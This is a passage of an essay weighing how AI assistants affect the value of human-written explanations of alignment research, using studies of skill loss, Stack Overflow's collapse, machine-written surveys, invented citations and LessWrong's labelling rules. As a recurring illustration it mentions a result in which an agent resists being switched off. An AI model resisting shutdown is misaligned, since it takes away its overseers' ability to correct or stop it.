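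However, readers ask follow-up questions only about what they know they have missed. In the earlier example of the agent that resists being switched off, a reader who never learns that the result assumes a perfect model of the environment won't ask what happens without one, but a good article will raise that question for them.

Authors also lose feedback when readers take their questions to a model. A commenter on Wentworth's call suggested finding out which parts of a draft work by sitting beside someone from the target audience and having them think aloud as they read. Questions put to a model contain much the same information, but the author never sees them, so the next reader gets stuck in the same place.

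### What the writer learns

Another person in that discussion started in the field by spending a few months writing unoriginal explanations of it, and called this a great way to learn. They said of their more recent writing, "I learned more through writing those things than anyone else will by reading them." This is one person's suspicion, but it matches the later complaint that many distillations from 2022 taught only the people who wrote them.

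In the shutdown example, a writer who works out the numbers may find the flaw in the design change that a reader could easily miss. If a model supplies the example, the article may be just as good, but the writer skips the step that would have taught them the most.

Contractor and Reyes have the most relevant data, because their students were writing explanations. Students who had ChatGPT do the work for them scored 1.50 standard deviations above the group without AI on the first essay, but 0.14 below it a week later, when they wrote alone. Students who used ChatGPT mainly to explain things gained little on the first essay but kept a modest advantage on the later test. The students chose how to use the tool, so the less motivated ones may have delegated more. Those who delegated everything were also only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

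### Anthropic's experiment on programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using the library. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without help.

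The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, an effect size of −0.74 (p = 0.01). This means a typical programmer who worked by hand would outscore about 77% of those who used the assistant. The assistant group was about two minutes faster, but that could have been due to chance. The biggest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

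Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they worked.

| Way of working | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had code written, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had all the code written | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
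| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The group without an assistant averaged about 65%, so the people in the first three rows did no worse. The two best scorers started out like the four who delegated everything, but then asked about the code they had been given. The table is only a source of hypotheses, because each row has so few people and nobody was randomly assigned to a way of working. Anthropic also says that the results don't show that the way of working caused the scores, and that a quiz given minutes after the task can't settle what happens to skills in the long run.

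This finding may also apply to writing a distillation, because finding the bug in a program resembles finding the bad step in an argument, and debugging was the skill that suffered most. Writers may be worse off than programmers, because a missing assumption produces no error message and a writer who delegates the draft may never get stuck. But the programmers were working as fast as they could for a flat fee, on a library they had no reason to care about. Someone who explains an alignment paper in order to enter the field has a strong reason to ask the follow-up questions.

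Other experiments with professional writing have had mixed results. Wu and colleagues, whom Shen and Tamkin cite, found that people wrote better emails and performance reviews with a model, but the improvement disappeared when they next worked alone. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found that a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. If distillers are like lawyers, novice distillers, who most need the practice, would gain the least from a machine draft.

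Writers can also write the draft themselves and use the model as a critic or a pupil. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) tested feedback from a model on 459 school students writing argumentative essays in English as a foreign language. The feedback improved their revisions slightly compared with no feedback (an effect of 0.19), but this doesn't show that they wrote better afterwards. In *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026), learners taught new words to a model that played the student. Those who took an active part tended to remember more, while one who typed little scored 60% lower than with the ordinary method. Learning vocabulary is very different from understanding alignment arguments, but a distiller could try the same thing by explaining a paper to a model from memory and prompting it for questions about whatever doesn't follow.

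## Do these tools lower the value of human distillation?

The argument that these tools lower the value of human distillation is mostly about price. In 2022, somebody who couldn't follow an alignment post had to hope that a distiller would take an interest in it and guess correctly which parts needed explaining. Now an AI assistant will explain any post within seconds, at whatever level the reader asks for, and answer questions about it, all for little or no money. A distiller who spends a week on a plain summary of the same post is offering readers something close to what they can already get from an assistant.

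This argument only requires the assistant to match the routine summary that somebody would otherwise have written, not the work of an excellent distiller. Many of the distillations written in 2022 are easy to match, and models seem to make the fewest mistakes when explaining a single document. One more summary could therefore add very little, even if clear explanation matters to the field as much as ever.

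### A worked case

Suppose that an article takes 40 hours to write and saves each of 100 readers three hours. It saves 300 hours in all, or 7.5 for every hour of writing. If an assistant would already have saved each reader two of those three hours, the article adds only one hour per reader, and the return falls to 2.5. If the assistant also halves the writing time, the return recovers to 5. In general,

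return = readers × (hours the article saves each reader − hours the assistant would save anyway) / hours of writing

These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on how much time the article saves beyond what the assistant already saves. If the assistant improved a little and saved each reader two and a half hours, the article would add only half an hour, and the return would drop back to 2.5 even with the faster writing. If the assistant saved each reader 2.8 hours, an article that took 20 hours to write would save readers only 20 more hours in total.

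The return on writing an article also depends on how many people read it. If half of its potential readers ask the assistant instead, the return halves, and those people miss the extra hour the article would have saved them.

Halving the writing time may be optimistic. In a study described by the University of Florida, Qiu and Shan found that people who used AI to write answers on a programming site posted almost 17% more answers a day than people who didn't. The same increase in output would cut the article's writing time from 40 hours to about 34, for a return of 2.9. Qiu and Shan also found that people who relied on AI too heavily could contribute less, because checking and refining its output takes effort.

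The formula leaves out what the writer learns, and it counts an hour saved by a misleading explanation the same as one saved by a sound explanation. Even so, writing a distillation with a return of 5, or of 2.9, is a good use of time. The fall from 7.5 matters only if the distiller could now do something better with those hours.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best measurements of people turning from human explanations to machine ones come from programming. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at, and two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

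Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to those sites after ChatGPT's release, and the gap had grown to around 25% by the end of April 2023. The remaining posts got about the same votes as before, so ChatGPT did not seem to be replacing only the bad ones.

The later numbers show a much larger change. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site, gives these counts from Stack Overflow's public database.

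| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The database omits deleted questions, so its counts shrink over time. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 for December 2024. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than the table suggests.

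Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Another 16% said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. The site still has some value for checking AI answers, but these visits evidently bring in few new questions.

### How much of the fall did ChatGPT cause?

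Stack Overflow was in decline well before ChatGPT. Its weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline in questions to June 2020. Many programmers blame the decline on moderators who quickly closed questions as duplicates and on a harsh tone towards beginners. Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn’t Start the Fire* connects a strike on the site to older tensions between its users and the company that runs it.

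*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* says that AI accelerated the decline but was not its only cause. Some of its evidence is weak. It presents the October 2023 layoffs at Stack Overflow's parent company as coming before the AI trend, but ChatGPT was almost a year old by then. The closure of Yahoo Answers in 2021 is a better example of a decline that predates ChatGPT.

The old trend cannot explain the whole collapse, though. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year. At that rate, roughly 33,000 would have remained in September 2026, a little over half the level of late 2022, but the number of questions fell by more than 99%. Part of the difference may be a spiral in which people stop asking, answerers lose their reason to visit, and the remaining questions go unanswered. ChatGPT could have started this spiral even if it directly replaced only some of the lost questions.

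Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that studies that compare Stack Overflow with other websites attribute to ChatGPT anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. They instead compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as legal advice and technical support, with 90 Reddit hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, over the same months.

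Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They found apparent effects at some of these dates as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates.

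Posts to communities for idle curiosity, including one where people ask for explanations suited to a five-year-old, fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release. These communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year, so the drop isn't clear evidence that people turned to chatbots instead, even though a chatbot can easily provide such explanations.

Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison ends in May 2023, early in ChatGPT's adoption, and drift of this size couldn't produce a 99% fall. Most likely, assistants caused most of Stack Overflow's decline but don't have the same effect everywhere people explain things. One explanation, which Ibrahim and Zaki attribute to Burtch and colleagues, is that people also go to online communities for recognition and shared experience. LessWrong is probably closer to Reddit than to Stack Overflow in this respect, because many of its users come to argue with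 people they know.

The evidence from Wikipedia is less clear. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) sorted new articles by their similarity to what ChatGPT would write on the same subject. Views and edits rose for the dissimilar articles but barely changed for the similar ones. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared languages spoken where ChatGPT was available with languages spoken where it was not. Visitor numbers changed significantly in four of the languages with access and two of those without, and changes in editing also appeared in both groups. If assistants were driving people away from Wikipedia in those early months, the effect was too small or too uneven to distinguish the two groups.

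### Which questions disappeared first

A distiller choosing what to write will care less about the total number of questions than about which explanations people stopped asking for. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to sort 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about Python by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to under 7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

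These are shares of a much smaller total. Han and colleagues also estimate that questions across 30 programming languages fell to about 80% below their earlier trend. If Python questions fell by the same proportion, about 20 remained of every 100 that the trend predicted. Basic questions would have fallen from 33 to one, and advanced questions from 15 to 11, so even advanced questions would have become fewer as their share grew.

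The difficulty labels are also rough. When four trained people sorted 324 questions to set a standard for the model, all four agreed on only 124. But the code in the questions became more complex as well, which supports the general pattern.

Han and colleagues' second factor is how much people had already written about a subject. Languages with more questions before ChatGPT tended to lose more of their activity afterwards, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found the same pattern in the first six months. A model has more examples to learn from when a subject is popular than when it is obscure.

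Han and colleagues also conclude that easy questions disappeared mainly from the well-documented subjects, but this is less convincing. After ChatGPT, the weekly decline in the share of basic questions steepened by 0.13 percentage points for popular tags and 0.11 for rare ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but rare tags have so few questions that a real change would be hard to detect.

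*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compares users who had mainly answered questions before ChatGPT with users who had mainly asked them. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, the established answerers wrote fewer answers, but the people asking accepted a larger share of them. The former askers began to write more answers, but these increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and a smaller share were accepted.

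This suggests that an easily produced first draft does not make a novice as useful as an expert. But the questions also changed over that year, and harder questions may have suited the experts.

### Which kinds of distillation are most exposed?

The difficulty of a topic, the amount already written about it, and the kinds of mistakes models make are also a reasonable guide to which kinds of human distillation models might replace in alignment. The ranking below is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured replacement separately for each kind.

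| Kind of distillation | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary entry for an established term | Very high | Many texts already define it |
| Answer to a newcomer's common question | High | People have answered it many times |
| Summary of one paper or post | High | The reader can give an assistant the whole text |
| New example that tests an argument | Medium | A model can do the sums but may miss the revealing case |
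| Comparison of several research agendas | Medium to low | Models make more mistakes with many sources and misjudge which ones matter |
| Account of ideas a researcher hasn't written down | Low | An assistant has nothing to read |
| Reformulation that changes how a field thinks | Low | The explanation is itself a research result |

The value of a distillation can depend more on its subject than on its format. A glossary entry for Goodhart's law is hardly worth writing again, but one for "ultracontribution", the Infrabayesianism term that JargonBot defined vaguely, could still save readers a lot of trouble. A human summary could also help when a post's author leaves out the motivation, because an assistant can make the post's sentences plainer but may have no source for what is missing.

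Much of what Wentworth asked for in 2022 is in the lower half of the table, and the learners' summaries that followed are in the upper half. Assistants have therefore most reduced the value of the distillations that experienced readers already found least useful. They have done less to replace the scarce kind Wentworth wanted, though that could change as models improve at conceptual reasoning.

When language models take over easy distillations, beginners lose a way into alignment research. Han and colleagues have a similar worry about easy questions, which were how newcomers entered a technical field. Beginners may still learn from writing a summary that no longer helps readers, but other people have less reason to read it and notice who wrote it.

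### Paid explainers in AI safety

If assistants had made human explanation worthless, we would expect funders to have stopped paying for it. The funding record in AI safety is short and mixed. AISafety.info ran two three-month Distillation Fellowships, in each of which a small team of paid editors improved the site's answers and added new ones. When the site soft-launched, it had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft.

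There appears to be no public record of a third round, or of any announcement that the programme had ended and why. The project's plans at the soft launch depended on funding and volunteers, and a lack of either would explain the absence of a third round. Another possible explanation, no better supported, is that the site's chatbot made the editors unnecessary, since answers to common questions are among the kinds of distillation most exposed to replacement by language models. The site might also have covered most of the common questions. It still puts human-written answers ahead of generated ones.

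The Frame Fellowship is evidence of continuing demand for people who explain AI safety to the public. It is a residential programme in San Francisco for people who make videos and other online content about the subject. Its first cohort ran from January to March 2026, long after capable AI assistants became common. The organisers chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and gave them funding, studio space and mentoring from established creators, including Rob Miles.

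The organisers report that the fellows produced over 260 pieces of content in eight weeks, with an estimated seven million views. About 60% of the fellows (six or seven people) later received funding or contracts from organisations in the field. When the organisers announced a second cohort for August to November 2026, they were still raising money for it.

View counts don't measure how much anybody understood, and the figures come from people seeking funds. More importantly, the Frame fellowship funds different work from the Distillation Fellowships. Its organisers want communicators who can get the attention and trust of people who have never thought about AI safety, whereas an assistant only explains the subject to people who ask. Frame therefore shows that funders still value human communicators, but it is little evidence of whether they would pay someone to write a careful account of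 a difficult proof.

### What assistants take from human explanations

The worked case assumes that the two hours the assistant saves don't depend on the article. Defenders of distillation can object that assistants explain things well partly because people have already explained them. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on programmers by Sharma, who noted that language models had learned from sites like Stack Overflow and were now "thinning the source that created them." del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned in 2023 that private conversations with a chatbot would leave less public writing for people and future models to learn from.

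An assistant can draw on human explanations from its training data or from a search. Search matters more for recent alignment work, which the training data may barely cover. A good distillation could improve the answers of every assistant that finds it, even for people who never visit the page.

This could greatly change the result of the worked case. Suppose the assistant saves each person two hours if it can retrieve the article and one hour if it can't. The article still saves each of its 100 readers three hours, two more than the assistant would have saved them without it. Another 200 people never open the article, but each saves an extra hour because the assistant has found it. The total is 100 × 2 + 200 × 1 = 400 hours. With 40 hours of writing, the return is 10, which is higher than before assistants existed.

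Nobody seems to have established whether anything like this happens in alignment. A fairly simple test would be to ask an assistant the same questions with and without a distillation in its collection, and have experts compare the answers. The gain should be largest when the original is hard to understand. If the original is already clear, or ten good explanations exist, another distillation probably adds almost nothing.

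Programming is some evidence against the dependence argument. Models have become much better at it while most activity on Stack Overflow has disappeared, so they evidently didn't need a steady supply of new questions and answers from there. They had other material, including documentation and code, and developers can train them on programs that pass tests. KIberblick considers it an open question whether documentation and code will be enough for new programming tools. Conceptual alignment research has no equivalent of a passing test, so models probably depend more on human explanations there than in programming.

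Public explanations, unlike private ones, also give researchers a shared text in which anyone can correct mistakes. KIberblick describes teams in which five people ask their assistants the same question, get five slightly different answers, and keep none of them where colleagues could find them. In alignment, this would leave five researchers with slightly different versions of the same argument. KIberblick recommends writing down any answer that took more than five minutes to get. A researcher who has spent an hour getting an assistant to explain a post properly could similarly check the explanation and publish it.

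### Writing for machine readers

If many people will learn an article's contents through an assistant, it may make sense to write partly for the assistant. Stack Overflow already sells its data to AI developers. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reprints a statement in which the company's head of community says that human-checked answers help train models and improve retrieval. The company has also launched a test version of an exchange where AI agents share and verify solutions. Its data sales give it an obvious interest in this view, but the basic point holds for any collection that an assistant searches.

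A search may give the model only a few passages of an article, so distillers should put the conditions for each important claim next to it. In the shutdown example, a distiller could write, "An agent with a perfect model of its environment will resist being switched off." Any search that finds the conclusion will then find the assumption too.

It should also help to define an unusual term again when it returns after a long gap, to name the researcher who holds a view, and to say near the top if the original author has since abandoned the position. Much of this would help human readers too, since those who arrive from a search engine often start in the middle.

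The drawback is that distillers whose work reaches people mainly through assistants receive fewer comments and votes, and may get no credit at all. Stack Overflow complains that AI tools use its answers without always crediting their writers. For distillers, this would add to the lack of recognition that Olah and Carter described. An article that improves thousands of an assistant's answers could help the field more than one with a hundred readers, yet look unread to its author and to anyone deciding whether to fund the next one.

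## Do shallow or false machine summaries make human distillation more valuable?

Easily produced machine explanations might also make good human ones more valuable. If more of what people find online wastes their time or misleads them, they have more reason to look for a writer they already trust.

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the market for used cars. Sellers know whether a car is a "lemon", a faulty car that looks fine, but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell for that little, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case only lemons are left. Readers have much the same trouble with explanations, because they can rarely tell whether one is sound before spending time on it.

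Suppose that a good explanation gains a reader three hours and a bad one costs two, counting the time it takes to undo the misunderstanding. If a share g of all explanations is good, then one by an unknown writer is worth, on average,

3g − 2(1 − g) = 5g − 2 hours

If 80% of explanations are good, one by an unknown writer is worth 2 hours to a reader on average. If only 20% are good, it is worth −1 hour, and sensible readers stop opening explanations by writers they don't know. An explanation by someone they know to be good is worth 3 hours in either case. At 80%, that is only 1 hour more than they would get from an unknown writer. At 20%, they would otherwise read nothing, so they gain the full 3 hours.

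Suppose 80 of the 100 explanations in a collection are good. Adding 100 bad ones brings the average value down to zero, and adding 300 instead brings it down to −1. The 80 good ones are still there, but readers no longer open those by unknown writers. The trusted writer gains only because everything else has become too risky to read. Readers get no more from that writer than before, and the field as a whole is worse off.

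### A flood of surveys

Survey articles, which review existing research on a subject, are probably the closest thing to distillation in academic publishing. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. In October 2025, its computer science section began considering surveys and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them, according to arXiv's notice, *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their own discretion.

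arXiv's reason for the change, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, was that generative AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new results. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles, and that it described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. The moderators are volunteers, as The Decoder noted, and can't read everything closely enough to judge it, so they now ask for proof of acceptance instead. Careful surveys by unknown human writers have to wait for that proof too.

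Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, compare the flood of AI-generated surveys to an attack that sends a website more requests than it can answer. They collected 10,063 computer science papers from 2020 to 2024 whose titles contained words such as "survey" or "overview". The number of these papers grew every year, and faster from around 2022. Their average score on a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text followed the same pattern, as did the number of people who posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. At least five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, appeared within about a month.

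This is decent evidence of a flood of surveys but weaker evidence that machines wrote them. Computer science grew in those years, AI-text detectors make mistakes, and a new standard attracts human reviewers too. Lin and colleagues also found that any two of ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic shared 60–70% of their references. They suspect the writers relied on the same models, though competent people surveying the same topic should also cite many of the same papers.

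Lin and colleagues make predictions about trust that closely fit Akerlof's argument. They expect that once researchers start to wonder whether a survey is a serious effort or a machine summary, good surveys will lose trust too. They also worry that people may mistake a much-surveyed topic for a well-understood one and leave it alone. But they didn't measure what readers do, so their paper doesn't show whether researchers have actually stopped opening surveys by strangers.

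### Invented references in published papers

Invented references are easier to count than shallow surveys, because you only have to show that the cited work doesn't exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that didn't exist, and half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. Rao and colleagues give the yearly rates for the same conferences.

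Other fields also show a rise. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked computing education papers, including those from the SIGCSE conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* in which Topaz and colleagues checked about 2.5 million biomedical papers.

| Papers | Earlier count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% of papers (2024) | 2.59% of papers (2025) |
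| Biomedical papers | 1 in 2,828 (2023) | 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| SIGCSE | 3 invented references (2025) | 17 invented references (2026) |

At NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, at least 53 of the 5,290 accepted papers had fabricated citations, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that put the total for 2025 preprints and journal articles at around 146,000.

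These numbers are still small. Even at the language-processing conferences, more than 97% of the 2025 papers had no known invented references, and a paper that has one may otherwise be sound. Models may not have caused all of the invented references. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) as possible causes. If explanations in general were this reliable, the average one would be far from worthless.

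The counts are more worrying as evidence of how well people check. An invented reference is about the easiest mistake to catch, yet these got past authors and reviewers, many of whom at NeurIPS are experts on the systems that produce them. Some papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, had invented references and still got 8 out of 10 from reviewers. One example from computing education gave a real title and the correct venue but listed entirely the wrong authors, all prominent in the field. Reviewers who miss such errors would probably also miss a dropped assumption, which is much harder to see. The peer review that arXiv now requires is therefore an imperfect guarantee.

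There is no comparable count for alignment writing. The best evidence there is how LessWrong has changed its rules.

### LessWrong's rules of 2026

LessWrong's earlier rules required people who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. At that rate, a 2,000-word explanation needed only 40 minutes of a person's attention. In practice, the style rule amounted to a ban on model-written text. Moderators enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

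LessWrong's new rules, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, depend mainly on who chose the words. Model-written text must go in a block that names the model or in a labelled, collapsible section.

| How the text came about | Label required? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it substantially | Yes |
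| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | No |
| A person wrote it using facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help | No |

A footnote to "substantially" reads "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, Oliver Habryka, one of the site's administrators, said that a model may suggest changes to a few scattered sentences, but if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs, the result needs a label. Writers may move a section on a model's advice or adopt a term it suggests, but not whole phrases. Software now rejects posts with too much unlabelled machine text, even from established users.

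The rules rest largely on TsviBT's essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. TsviBT argues that even when a person and a model produce exactly the same text, it matters to readers which of them wrote it, because readers also want to deal with the mind behind the text. Someone who makes a claim in public stakes some of their reputation on it. Readers can ask the writer what a term means, which alternatives they rejected, and where they are least sure. Over time, readers learn which writers to believe on which subjects.

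Testimony also lets readers trace a claim back to its origin. TsviBT gives the example of a man who judges Alice harshly because Bob calls her a cheat and Carol calls her a liar. Bob and Carol have both relied on Eve, so the man is mistaking one witness for two. A reader could make the same mistake with five machine summaries that agree about an alignment argument, if all five derive from one forum post.

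LessWrong adopted a weaker version of this view. Its moderators hold that a model's words aren't the testimony of the person who publishes them, but take no position on whether those words can be testimony of any kind. Suppose a reader asks a writer why they are so confident of a claim, and the writer rereads the sentence, which a model supplied, and finds that they aren't confident of it. The post has misinformed the reader about what the writer believes, even if the claim is true. The moderators think this happens often when models edit, because the models add qualifiers and swap words without the writer noticing.

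TsviBT's argument also counts against some human distillation. He complains about people who repeat "mere summaries of consensus" and about review papers that cite everything and compress nothing. He also asks why anyone would post machine text that contains nothing surprising. A distiller could answer that an explanation familiar to specialists may surprise a newcomer. Still, someone who has only paraphrased a paper can testify to little beyond "I read this and think it says the following".

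### Objections to the label

One moderator thought the new rules didn't discourage machine text enough. In this moderator's view, posting on the site implies that each sentence is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, but someone who hasn't written the sentences may never have considered whether they are. This bothered the moderator more than false statements beginning with "I". The moderator also thought that most people who use a model heavily for writing are making a mistake, and wanted the blocks of machine text to look like quotations so that nobody skimming a post could mistake them for the author's own words.

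Established authors had the opposite objection. Neel Nanda, one of them, had used Gemini to turn his dictation into several popular posts. He read the rules as requiring him to label those posts, and to him the label suggested "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. He suggested a tag with several levels of AI involvement, or a statement that he stood by the text as firmly as if he had written every word.

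The moderators objected to the tag because a post that is "50% AI written" leaves readers unable to tell which half is testimony. They were more sympathetic to the proposed statement, which was close to the standard they wanted for the site, but they didn't trust people to apply it to themselves. They had seen new users, and a number of established ones, wrongly claim to stand behind machine text. In the end they told Nanda that his posts were fine without labels, and offered to look at other heavily edited posts before publication.

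That outcome is reasonable, but it differs slightly from the written rule. The Continuity Project's *configuration vs cultivation*, which discusses the March 2026 update, argues that the best reason for LessWrong's policy is that established users have a reputation to lose, while new writers and AI agents have none. Readers make the same allowance. One commenter said that posts by Jan Kulveit, another established author, had almost always been valuable even though some sentences sounded like AI, and that it would be unfair to box them up for readers to ignore. If people judge a text by the name on it even when they know a model helped, the name has become more useful, as the lemons argument predicts.

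The label creates its own lemons problem. Several readers said they skip labelled blocks, and one was glad of them because "then I'll know who to ignore". If most readers do this, writers with good machine-assisted explanations have a reason to hide the assistance, and the explanations that are still labelled will be worse on average. Habryka had tried to prevent this by making the blocks unobtrusive, with little more than a different typeface, but many readers then couldn't see them. One almost complained that the announcement broke its own rule before noticing that the part Claude wrote was in a block.

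### An explainer that fooled the moderators

In early 2026, LessWrong's moderators chose *Solar Storms*, an explanation of how eruptions on the sun could damage electricity grids, for special promotion. Its author had said that AI helped with the research. The post called it a "coin flip" whether a storm's magnetic field points south, the dangerous direction, and claimed that only one working satellite at a certain point between the Earth and the sun could give warning of it.

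Jeffrey Heninger, who had worked on the physics of fusion plasmas, pointed out errors in a diagram and then sent the post to a specialist in space plasmas. The verdict was that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong." The direction of the field depends largely on where the Earth is relative to a known boundary in the solar wind, so it isn't random, and several satellites are relevant. The author had run the text through more than one AI fact-checker. The moderator who defended promoting the post conceded that it had more errors than he would have wanted, but he tentatively thought the main point still held.

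This is only one case, and the post was about physics, but it is an unusually clear example of readers failing to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Votes didn't help, because a vote from a physicist who checked the facts looks the same as one from somebody who enjoyed the prose. A commenter suggested a separate vote for people willing to confirm that a post is mostly correct, with a penalty for abusing it.

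The labels wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Under the 2026 rules, a post needs no label if a person wrote every word, even if the facts came from a model. One commenter on the rules said they cared far more about where the facts came from than about who wrote the sentences. This seems right for a distillation, because a reader who builds on a wrong definition is no better off if a human phrased it.

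### Where the lemons argument fails

A trusted name helps only the readers who already know it. "Written by a human" isn't a good enough sign of quality, because the human distillations of 2022 were mixed. Newcomers, who need explanations most, are also the least likely to recognise the good writers. Suppose that before the flood of machine summaries, 100 people would have read a good article, each gaining one hour more than a stranger's article would have given them. After the flood, only those who know the writer's name open it, and each gains three hours. If 25 of them know the name, the total gain falls from 100 hours to 75. It rises only if more than a third of the readers know the name. A capable beginner whom nobody has heard of would contribute almost nothing, because almost nobody would open the article.

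The argument also fails if readers can judge quality quickly. If a reader could recognise a good explanation in ten minutes, and only 20% were good, finding one would take about five attempts, or 50 minutes. A trusted name would then save 50 minutes rather than three hours. *Solar Storms* and the summary of Carlsmith's essay that lost the word "safely" suggest that ten minutes is often not enough for technical material. It may be enough to reject the worst machine-written surveys, such as those in which Lin and colleagues found phrases like "as an AI language model".

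Another weakness of the comparison with used cars is that a bad explanation can go unnoticed. The buyer of a lemon finds out when the car breaks down, and is more careful next time. Someone who has absorbed a slightly wrong account of an alignment argument may never find out, and may recommend it to others. People also accept worse explanations because they are convenient. In the experiments on summaries, few participants opened the linked sources. Bad explanations can therefore increase the need for good ones without increasing the demand, in which case distillers would not find it easier to get readers or a salary.

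Finally, readers who have given up on unknown writers can ask an assistant as well as turn to trusted humans. By the same formula, an assistant whose explanations are good 80% of the time is worth two hours, which cuts the trusted writer's advantage back to one hour. At 96%, the assistant is worth 2.8 hours and the advantage is 12 minutes. The flood of bad posts then matters much less, except where the assistant's search picks them up and the assistant repeats them. This is the most damaging objection in the long run, because developers are working to reduce the error rates it depends on. For now, readers often don't notice the errors that remain, so many probably can't tell whether their assistant's explanations are good 80% or 96% of the time.

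Models could in principle earn reputations. One LessWrong user proposed giving each model an account to post under its own name and gain or lose karma. The site's earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* had a narrow exception for an AI agent with little-known information that it believes would greatly improve humanity's prospects. A public record of a model's mistakes would be more useful than a general warning that models make them. The record would have to start again with each new version, though, and developers replace models every few months.

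### Explaining, checking and vouching

So far, the trusted writer has written the explanation, checked it against the original, and put their name to it. The lemons argument supports only the need for the checking and the endorsement. Readers in a market flooded with poor explanations need someone reliable to tell them which ones are sound, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

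If checking is much quicker than writing, experts should do more of it. Suppose it takes 40 hours to write an explanation by hand and eight to check a machine's properly, which is about what JargonBot's developer allowed for understanding a dense post. In 40 hours an expert could write one good explanation, worth three hours to each reader, or check five. Even if one of the five was still bad after checking, the set would be worth 4 × 3 − 2 = 10 hours to somebody who read them all, far more than the three from writing one. But only 80% of the explanations under the expert's name would then be good, the same share as for strangers' explanations before machine-written ones became common, and readers who got the bad one might stop relying on the expert's name.

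People are also worse at checking than these numbers imply, especially when something has been left out. LessWrong's moderators were surprised at how badly users judge whether they really endorse machine text, and the author who dictated a long series of posts saw only on a second reading that the cleaned-up versions were useless. One commenter called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", meaning that the effort is evidence of thought. TsviBT adds that writing makes the writer think of more, and that verifying a text is very different from producing it. This is probably true of difficult conceptual arguments, so an expert may have to write most of the explanation of one in order to check it.

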